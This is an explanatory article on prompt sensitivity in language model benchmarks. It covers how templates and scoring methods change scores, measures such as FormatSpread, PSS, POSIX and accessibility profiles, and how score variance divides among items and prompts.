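# Prompt sensitivity in language model evaluation and its relation to model scale

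## What a prompt contains and how a benchmark score is produced

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and continues it. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what such a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, usually with an answer key, and the score is normally the percentage of items the model gets right. An evaluator can present the same item in many ways, and the score often changes even when only the presentation differs. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers or scores change across prompt variants, which are ways of presenting an item that should not change its correct answer.

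*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes benchmarks as proxies for some broader ability that is hard to pin down. People use the scores to compare models or to decide whether a model is fit for use. If changing the punctuation in a prompt changes the score, the score partly reflects the punctuation as well as the ability.

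### From dataset to prompt

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an old multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, is a simple example of how a benchmark works. One of its items asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The dataset record for this item contains the question, four possible answers and a label for the correct one. The correct answer, listed first, is that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model. The wrong answers mention anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis, greater support for American leadership under Obama, and less use of the dollar.

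The evaluator turns that record into a prompt using a template, the fixed wording and layout into which each item goes. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) separates the instruction ("answer the following question") from the item itself and from any worked examples. The template also sets the order of the answer options and whether they are labelled with letters, numbers or nothing.

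Evaluators have made these choices differently even for a single well-known benchmark, MMLU. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compared three programs for running it: the code of the benchmark's creators; HELM, the Stanford framework introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022); and a software library from the non-profit EleutherAI. The programs produced three variants of the financial crisis item. Bold type marks each departure from the original.

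| Part of the prompt | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | Same words, **one extra space** | **No opening line** |
| Label before the question | None | **"Question:"** | **"Question:"** |
| Question | Dataset wording | Dataset wording | Dataset wording |
| Label before the options | None | None | **"Choices:"** |
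| Options | Lettered A to D | Lettered A to D | Lettered A to D |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

A person sitting an exam would hardly notice the difference.

Evaluators often put example questions with their answers before the item. This is called few-shot prompting (zero-shot means no examples), and evaluators usually use five examples for MMLU. The examples show the model what form of answer to give, which makes it more likely to reply with a letter. The choice and order of the examples can also vary.

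Chat models take input in separate message slots. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user prompt holds the user's request. An evaluator can put the instruction in the system prompt and the item in the user prompt, or put both in the user prompt. Providers sometimes restrict this choice. When Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tried to run one standard prompt on every model, the interface for Anthropic's Claude 2 models rejected it because it lacked Anthropic's message format.

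### From prompt to score

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Evaluators get an answer from these probabilities in two main ways.

Generation scoring reads the answer from text that the model writes. The software picks a next token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Replies often vary even at temperature zero, which should give the same reply every time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and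 the European Union, says that one reason is the way a provider batches requests. A difference between two prompts can therefore be noise, and the guidance recommends several trials per item.

The software then finds the answer in the reply, typically by searching for a set pattern, and compares it with the key. For the financial crisis item, it looks for the letter A. This step depends on the model replying in the expected form. Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 models answered in whole sentences even after five examples with single-letter answers, so they added an instruction for those models alone: "Answer with only a single letter."

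Likelihood scoring needs no written reply. The software takes each option in turn, computes how probable it is as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. For a prompt *x* and an option *a* made of *m* tokens, the quantity is

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

An option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens. This rule penalizes long options because every extra token lowers the total. For example, a single-token option with probability 0.4 beats a four-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.7, because the longer option's total probability is about 0.24. If the evaluator divides each sum by the number of tokens, as many do, the longer option wins. Other corrections divide by length in bytes, or subtract the log-probability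 that the option would have without the question. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by comparing only the probabilities of the letters A to D.

The method used to determine a model's answer can change both its score and its ranking. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not an option, while the correct letter is the most probable of the four letters. The original MMLU code compares only the letters, so it marks the answer correct. HELM uses the text the model would actually write, so it marks it wrong. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI library compared the full answers, letter and text together. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6 percent with the original code, 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with the EleutherAI library, which also ranked a smaller model, Falcon-40B, first. EleutherAI's developers later changed their version to match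 the original. Other methods exist, and *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares five ways of determining a model's choice.

The choice of scoring method depends a good deal on the kind of model. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. Biderman and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring for base models and for weak ones, because it can detect some knowledge of the answer in a model that cannot yet write a usable reply. They consider generation scoring closer to how people use chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in practice, likelihood scoring is more common during a model's initial training and matching written answers is standard afterwards. The choice also depends on access, because many commercial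 providers do not reveal the probabilities that likelihood scoring requires. For that reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, uses likelihood scoring for models with downloadable weights and generation scoring for closed ones. A gap between the two groups on such a benchmark could come partly from the difference in scoring.

The last step is to average over items, which can be done in more than one way. The official MMLU figure counts every question equally. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points, according to Biderman and colleagues. The harness is the whole procedure around the model, including the prompt, option order, decoding settings, tools and scoring. Two scores are comparable only if their harnesses match. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments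 on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, still described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

Model scale usually means the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and sometimes the amount of computation used in training. The parameter count has become ambiguous because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested a Mistral model that has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time. It is larger than an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

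### Changes of wording and changes of strategy

Some changes to a prompt, such as a paraphrase, a colon in place of a full stop, or an extra line break, leave the task unchanged. Mizrahi and colleagues asked models to write a word without a given letter, then replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction. The accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 19 to 81 percent, while that of the smaller Flan-T5-Large fell from 54 to 12 percent. Neither wording gives more help with the task, so these swings most likely reflect sensitivity to form.

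Other changes help the model do the task, such as adding worked examples or using chain-of-thought prompting, in which the evaluator asks the model to reason step by step before answering. A higher score after such a change is not a sign of fragility, but it can make comparisons between models misleading. Mai and Liang point to a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.04 percent, obtained with an elaborate chain-of-thought method, with a GPT-4 score obtained with ordinary five-shot prompting. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below the 86.4 percent reported for GPT-4.

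A change in a prompt's wording can also change the strategy a model uses. Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from chain-of-thought in 29 open-weight models, using 24 randomly drawn templates to average out the effects of surface wording. The comparison condition asked for only the final answer, but many models wrote out their reasoning anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all replies ran long when the prompt didn't mention showing work, and a third still did when models were told not to show work under any circumstances. Not every long reply contained reasoning, but most of those the researchers sampled did. Rewording one sentence therefore changed how much the models reasoned.

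To force a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought raised the score of the commercial model Qwen4-Max by 16.0 points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly. Getting direct answers for comparison is becoming harder, since users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

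"Prompt choice" can therefore mean several things. Mizrahi and colleagues use paraphrases of an instruction. Liang and colleagues, when they test robustness, include typing errors in the item itself. Biderman and colleagues compare a prompt that lists the options and scores the letter with one that shows only the question and scores the full answer. On ARC-Easy, a mostly four-option test, GPT-NeoX-20B got 26.5 percent with the first, about what guessing would give, and 72.4 percent with the second, but that comparison changes the prompt and the scoring together. The broadest meaning covers the whole set-up around a model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports about 33 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software engineering benchmark with a simple set-up, against 62.2 percent for the best public set-up, which could include special prompts, retries and extra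 computation. To interpret a claim that prompts matter more or less than models, a reader needs to know which of these the researchers varied.

### What "true capability" could mean

In one of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks, the model has to find a rhyming word. Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74 percent when each used its best template, but they averaged only 17 and 15 percent over all the templates. Whether these models seem able to rhyme therefore depends on which of the two scores is used.

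One way to read a benchmark score is as average performance over reasonable prompts. This average is useful to a buyer whose staff or customers will type requests in their own words, and Mizrahi and colleagues want model developers to report it as standard. However, it is hard to define which prompts are reasonable, because there is no natural list of all the ways to ask a question, and paraphrases written by another language model may look little like what customers type. The International Network advises testing under conditions close to the intended use.

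A company that will build a model into a product with one fixed template can search for the template that works best, so the model's best achievable performance is a better guide than its average performance. The same is true when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, because a malicious user can try a hundred prompts and needs only one that works. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, recommends that such tests probe the upper limit of a model's abilities, using careful prompts, external tools and several attempts. The institute cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

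When an evaluator tries 200 templates on 100 items, the best-scoring template will come out on top partly by luck. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning as a starting point. Even then, a better prompt may exist, so failing to find one that works is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

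The strictest score counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every prompt. If a model gets items 1 to 8 of a ten-item test right under one prompt and items 3 to 10 right under another, its average and best scores are both 80 percent, but its strictest score is 60 percent. This score is useful where one unlucky phrasing could do harm, such as in a medical advice line. Liang and colleagues used worst-case accuracy of this sort in HELM. When they counted a model's worst results under changes such as typing errors, the accuracy of a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on questions about stories dropped from 72.6 to 38.9 percent. However, worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the list of prompts. Adding a prompt can lower it but never raise it, so a long or perverse enough list will make almost any model look incapable.

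The International Network recommends mean accuracy for typical use and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The worst case is the model's lowest score for a medical advice line, but its highest score for help with a cyberattack.

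## Measures of prompt sensitivity

### Spread and standard deviation

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, which is a model's highest score minus its lowest across a set of prompt variants. If $s_i$ is the score under variant $i$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i s_i - \min_i s_i$$

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure and FormatSpread, a method for estimating it. FormatSpread changes only a prompt's layout, using a set of rules to vary the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, capitalization and the numbering of options. On one task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 percent.

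The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, using models from 2022 and 2023. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. That model is now several generations old, so its result is a poor guide to current models.

Testing every format on every item takes many model calls. FormatSpread therefore uses half of a fixed number of calls to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of items and gives more batches to the formats that still have a good chance of being the best (or worst). With 51,200 calls and 320 formats, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the calls were divided equally among the formats. A search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points on Llama 2 70B.

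Testing more prompt variants tends to produce a larger spread because an extra variant can raise the spread but never lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks. Two spreads are comparable only if the evaluators used similar variants and the same number of them. Chance also inflates the spread, especially on small benchmarks, because the highest and lowest scores are partly due to luck.

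*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses the standard deviation of the scores across templates instead, which takes every score into account. Suppose a model scores 0.62, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.84 under five prompts. Its average is 0.72, its spread is 0.22 and its standard deviation is about 0.07. Another model that scores 0.62, 0.62, 0.68, 0.84 and 0.84 has the same average and spread, but its standard deviation is 0.10 because most of its scores are near the extremes.

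### Maximum, average and combined scores

A model that fails every item under every prompt has a spread of zero, so the spread alone is no use for choosing a model. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed four measures that take performance level into account. The table gives their values for the five scores 0.62, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.84.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest score | 0.84 |
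| Average | Mean of the scores | 0.72 |
| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − average) | 0.88 |
| Combined score | Saturation × maximum | 0.74 |

Saturation is high when a typical prompt works nearly as well as the best one. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing a model for many different jobs, such as a general chatbot, which needs to be both capable and robust. In their rhyming task, the two models that tied at 74 percent with their best templates get combined scores of only about 0.32 and 0.30 because their averages were low.

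The combined score can fall when a model improves. A model that scores 0.10 under four prompts and 0.60 under a fifth has a combined score of 0.36. If the fifth score alone rises to 0.90, the combined score falls to 0.32. The combined score also depends only on the maximum and the average, so it is the same for the two models with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.10. Reporting the maximum and average alongside the combined score is safer.

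Mizrahi and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark's original prompt gives a typical result. They took the score under that prompt, subtracted the model's average over all paraphrases and divided by the standard deviation. Alpaca-13B, an early instruction-tuned model, scored more than one standard deviation above its average on 7 of 10 simple language tasks, so reporting only the original-prompt scores would have overstated its typical performance on those tasks.

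### Flips on individual items

A model's overall benchmark score can stay the same across prompts while its answers to individual items change. In the earlier ten-item example, the model scored 80 percent under both prompts, so the spread was zero, but four items flipped between right and wrong.

PromptSensiScore (PSS), which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced, counts these flips. It compares every pair of prompts on every item:

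$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\left|y_{ij}-y_{ik}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under prompt $j$ and 0 if not. For tasks with no answer key, $y_{ij}$ can be a grade between 0 and 1 from a language model that evaluates the replies (an LLM judge). With right-or-wrong scoring, PSS is the probability that the model gets a random item right under one of two randomly chosen prompts and wrong under the other. In the ten-item example it is 0.4.

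Zhuo and colleagues used 12 templates in four styles, including some that give the model a role and some that appeal to emotion. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same measure and templates.

As a rule of thumb, Zhuo and colleagues call a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1. That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. With 12 prompts, an item that the model gets right under 11 of them adds 0.17 to the sum over items, and an evenly split item adds 0.55. A model could therefore answer more than half of the items wrong under one of the 12 prompts and still have a PSS below 0.1. Any model that averages above about 95 percent accuracy over the 12 prompts will also meet the threshold, however its errors are distributed. This is a ceiling effect, meaning that scores have less room to vary as they approach 100 percent.

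PSS also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) captures these changes by measuring "ambiguity", the share of items on which at least two prompts produce different answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B stayed close to 29 percent across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, but the model's answer changed on 52 percent of the items.

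Ganesh and colleagues argue that stable and unstable errors cause different kinds of harm. One example question concerns a pregnant patient who may have Lyme disease. The base model Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked several times would see that the base model was unreliable, but the instruction-tuned model's mistake would look more trustworthy because it was repeated.

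Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it. Ganesh and colleagues also use self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer to an item. This measure has no built-in tendency to rise or fall with the number of prompts.

### Sensitivity and consistency in classification

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, designed a pair of measures for developers who use a model to sort text into categories. The developer rephrases the instruction $Q$ times and records the label that the model gives each text. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of rephrasings under which text $x$ gets label $y$, and let $C$ be the number of possible labels. The sensitivity for that text is the normalized entropy

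$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x)$$

The measure is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if the model uses all the labels equally often. With six labels, an even split between two of them gives 0.39. The calculation doesn't require correct labels, so a developer can run it on real, unlabelled customer messages.

Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find a fault in a prompt for sorting questions by type. Llama 3 70B was most sensitive on questions about dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. These questions belonged in the "Number" category, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying so. For the Hindenburg question, sensitivity dropped from 0.67 to 0.08, and the model answered correctly on 29 of 30 rephrasings, up from 17.

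The other measure, consistency, does need an answer key. It compares two texts $x$ and $x'$ that belong in the same category:

$$\text{consistency}(x,x') = 1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|p(y \mid x)-p(y \mid x')\right|$$

The evaluator averages this over all pairs of texts in the category. If a model is sensitive but consistent, rephrasing the prompt causes similar mistakes throughout the category, and a better prompt may fix many of them at once. If it is sensitive and inconsistent, the problem may lie in the model. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) when the researchers excluded cases with sensitivity below 0.05.

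Neither measure can replace accuracy. A model that gives every text the same label gets perfect scores for sensitivity and consistency, even though its labels are useless. Choosing labels at random produces a very poor sensitivity score but, given enough rephrasings, nearly perfect consistency, because every text ends up with the same even mix of labels. Both measures also require a fixed list of labels.

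### Changes in probability

A model may give the same reply to two prompts but assign that reply a much higher probability under one of them. POSIX, an index from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, picks this up. The evaluator collects the model's reply $y_j$ to each prompt variant $x_j$, then computes how probable that reply would have been under every other variant. For one item with $n$ variants,

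$$\psi = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i)-\log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the length of the reply in tokens. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all items. It is zero if swapping prompts never changes the probability of a reply, and it has no upper limit. For example, if a swap makes a five-token reply 20 times less likely, the term for that pair is about 0.6.

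Chatterjee and colleagues designed POSIX to rise when a model gives more distinct replies, when those replies are more evenly mixed, when they differ more in meaning, or when the model's confidence in a fixed reply varies more. In their tests, it rose with all four. It also works for open-ended writing, where there may be no correct answer. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B had a POSIX of 1.12 across templates, roughly a threefold change in probability per token, but only 0.16 across paraphrases, a change of less than a fifth. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases usually had the largest effect.

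POSIX does not measure correctness, so a confidently wrong model can score well. It can also penalize a model for expressing the same idea in different words. The evaluator needs access to token probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 prompts per item, which requires 420 comparisons for each item and would require nearly 6 million for MMLU's roughly 14,000 items.

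The choice of measure may affect conclusions about model size. Chatterjee and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive, while Zhuo and colleagues, using PSS, concluded that larger models were more robust. Newer measures are based more on how the model processes its input. For example, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a measure that compares how parts of the input combine to influence the output.

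### Worst-prompt performance

Most of the studies above put many items into the same template. Real users write each request from scratch, and a wording that works for one request may fail for another. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, therefore find the worst wording separately for each request and then average:

$$\text{worst-prompt performance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}$$

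Here $s_{ij}$ is the score on request $i$ under wording $j$. The result can be far lower than the score under any single prompt, as in the ten-item example.

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, which people then checked and corrected. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, estimated the percent chance that each reply was better than its own reply, so a score of 50 means equal quality. Llama 2 70B averaged 29.2, but its worst-prompt performance was 9.4 and its best-prompt performance 54.9.

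These extremes depend on the number of wordings. Llama 2 70B's worst-prompt performance was 21.0 with two wordings per request, 14.0 with five, and 9.4 with all eleven, and it was still falling slowly. Randomness in the replies or the judging would also make the worst case look worse, because the lowest score can reflect unlucky grades as well as bad prompts.

Best-prompt performance is also a flawed measure because users may not know which wording is best. The researchers showed Llama 2 70B the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it reply better. It chose correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

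### Accessibility profiles

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to describe typical, best-case and worst-case performance together. The method starts with an item's accessibility, $A$, the probability that the model answers the item correctly under a randomly chosen reasonable wording. In practice, this is the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. The accessibility profile is the full set of these values across a benchmark.

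Two numbers from the profile show how a model would do over several attempts, each with a new wording. Access@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-A)^k\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[A^k\right]$$

The averages are taken over items. On a ten-item benchmark, one imaginary model, the narrow one, answers six items correctly under every wording and the other four under none. A second, the broad one, answers each of the ten items correctly under only 60 percent of wordings.

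| Measure | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Access@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| PSS (with many wordings) | 0 | 0.48 |

The two models have the same average score. PSS reflects their difference in stability, but not the four additional items that the broad model can answer correctly. The broad model is much better if a user can check each answer and try again, while the narrow model is much better if nobody will check the answers.

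Faghih and colleagues tested about twenty models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per item. One language model wrote the wordings, and others checked that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they reviewed. On MMLU, the models' median accuracy was 70.6 percent with the original wording. The median share of items that a model got right under every wording was 46.1 percent, and the median share under at least one wording was 87.2 percent.

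The researchers compared 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than 2 points. In 53 percent of the pairs, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Much of this follows from arithmetic. Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly equal averages, a model that leads on one must trail on the other. Many of the reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. But some were large enough to matter. On a test of software tool use, for example, GPT-5.4-Mini led the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 6.8 on Access@5.

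Part of this variation could have been sampling noise, so the researchers also asked four models the same questions repeatedly without changing the wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two replies from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different. Changing the wording increased disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

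Profiles can also show changes that accuracy alone does not. Turning on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average, but the share of items they got right under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Like worst-prompt performance, the share of items answered correctly under every tested wording shrinks as the evaluator adds wordings. Reliable@5 avoids this problem because it fixes the number of attempts at five, however many wordings the evaluator tests. However, the profile still depends on which wordings count as reasonable. Faghih and colleagues gave every machine-written wording equal weight, although real users surely favour some over others.

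### Choosing a measure

Cao and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter. The table lists four of their seven models, with the best value among all seven in bold. The standard deviation is across wordings of the same request, so a lower value means the model is more stable.

| Model | Average | Best prompt | Worst prompt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 15.3 | 36.6 | 4.4 | **11.8** |
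| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 39.9 | 5.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | **31.0** | **62.4** | 8.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 54.9 | **9.4** | 15.6 |

Gemma 1.1 7B scores highest on average and with the best prompts, while Llama 2 70B scores slightly higher with the worst prompts. Gemma 1.1 2B is the most stable model but has the lowest average of the seven. Its scores vary little because it does badly on most requests, however they are worded.

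The average score across prompt templates, reported with its standard deviation, suits a buyer whose staff will write their own prompts, while the maximum score suits a company that will use one fixed template.

Access@k with a large *k* reflects the risk from dangerous abilities better than the score of the single best template, because an attacker can change the prompt for each task. For a medical advice line, Reliable@k or worst-prompt performance is more suitable.

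Evaluators can use PSS, POSIX and the measures of Errica and colleagues to find where a model is unstable and check whether a new prompt has helped. They also need to report accuracy, because a model that confidently gives the same wrong answer every time can score very well on all of these measures. To separate the effect of prompts from that of items or chance, evaluators have to divide the total variance among the three.

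## Dividing score variation among models, items, prompts and chance

### Variance between items and within items

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the scores of a model that is right a fraction $p$ of the time have a variance of $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.09 at 90 percent, and zero at 0 or 100 percent.

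Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a robustness test from Meta, split this variance into a part that comes from items and a part that comes from prompts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under prompt variant $j$ and 0 if not. Let $\bar Y_i$ be the item's average over all $n$ variants, and $\bar Y$ the average over all items and variants. The distance of one result from the overall average is then the sum of two smaller distances:

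$$Y_{ij}-\bar Y = (\bar Y_i-\bar Y) + (Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared distances plus twice their product. The products cancel out because, for any one item, $\bar Y_i-\bar Y$ is constant and the values of $Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i$ add up to zero. Averaging over all $N$ items and $n$ variants leaves

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\bar Y_i-\bar Y)^2}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bar Y_i(1-\bar Y_i)}_{\text{within items}}$$

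The law of total variance splits the variance in a model's scores into variance between items and variance within items. The first is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong, and the second is large when many items switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues define a model's brittleness as the variance within items divided by the total.

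Here is an example with four items and four prompts.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Item average | Squared distance from 0.5 | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.125** | **0.125** |

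The score is 50 percent with every prompt, so the spread in scores across prompts is zero. Yet half of the total variance of 0.25 comes from prompts, because the answers to items C and D switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes.

If item D had the same results as item C, prompts 1 and 3 would score 75 percent and prompts 2 and 4 would score 25 percent. The spread would rise to 50 points, but the prompt share would still be half, because it depends on how often items flip and not on whether the flips cancel out in the score.

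PSS, which counts flips between pairs of prompts, equals the variance within items multiplied by $2n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. The two measures therefore contain the same information, and PSS is one third in this example. Splitting the variance also lets us compare the variance within items with the differences between items. Of the two imaginary models that averaged 60 percent, the narrow one gets the same six items right under every wording, so its prompt share is zero. The broad one gets every item right under 60 percent of wordings, so its prompt share is 100 percent.

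How often a model's answers flip between right and wrong depends on its accuracy as well as the share of variance that comes from prompts, because the total variance depends on accuracy. Suppose half of a model's variance comes from prompts. If the model averages 80 percent over many prompts, two random prompts will give different results on about 16 percent of items. If it averages 95 percent, the results will differ on only about 5 percent.

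### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They ran each on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They changed the items in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Added text can be a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation of the question. The last group is paraphrases written by another language model, GPT-4o.

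The table shows how many percentage points a model's average accuracy fell under the most harmful change in each group, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original items (%) | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 66.4 | 43.5 |
| Drop from word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Drop from padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
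| Drop from added text | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Drop from paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, while paraphrases lowered most models' scores by less than a point. Part of that gap arises because the word-level group contains six changes and each of the others only three, so it is more likely to include a very harmful one. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results understate what it can do. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

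The largest drop came from putting quotation marks around the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on four-option questions. The scoring software accepted only answers inside a special tag, so some of the drop may come from replies it could not read.

Some of the changes were severe. In the default setting, each word had a 50 percent chance of getting typing errors, far more than in most people's typing. To check that the questions were still answerable, the researchers had an LLM judge review 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes. The judge found that only five had lost crucial information, and human experts who reviewed a smaller sample agreed with it 94 percent of the time. This check supports the claim that the correct answers stayed the same, but it doesn't show that real prompts look like these.

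On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6 to 1.8. The models copied the broken words into their code. For example, a model that saw "numbe r" in the prompt might write the same thing in its program, which then would not run. The logic was often still sound, so these scores are a poor measure of whether the models understood the task.

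When Romanou and colleagues divided the variance on the multiple-choice tests, prompts accounted for about half of it in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The prompt share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four benchmarks.

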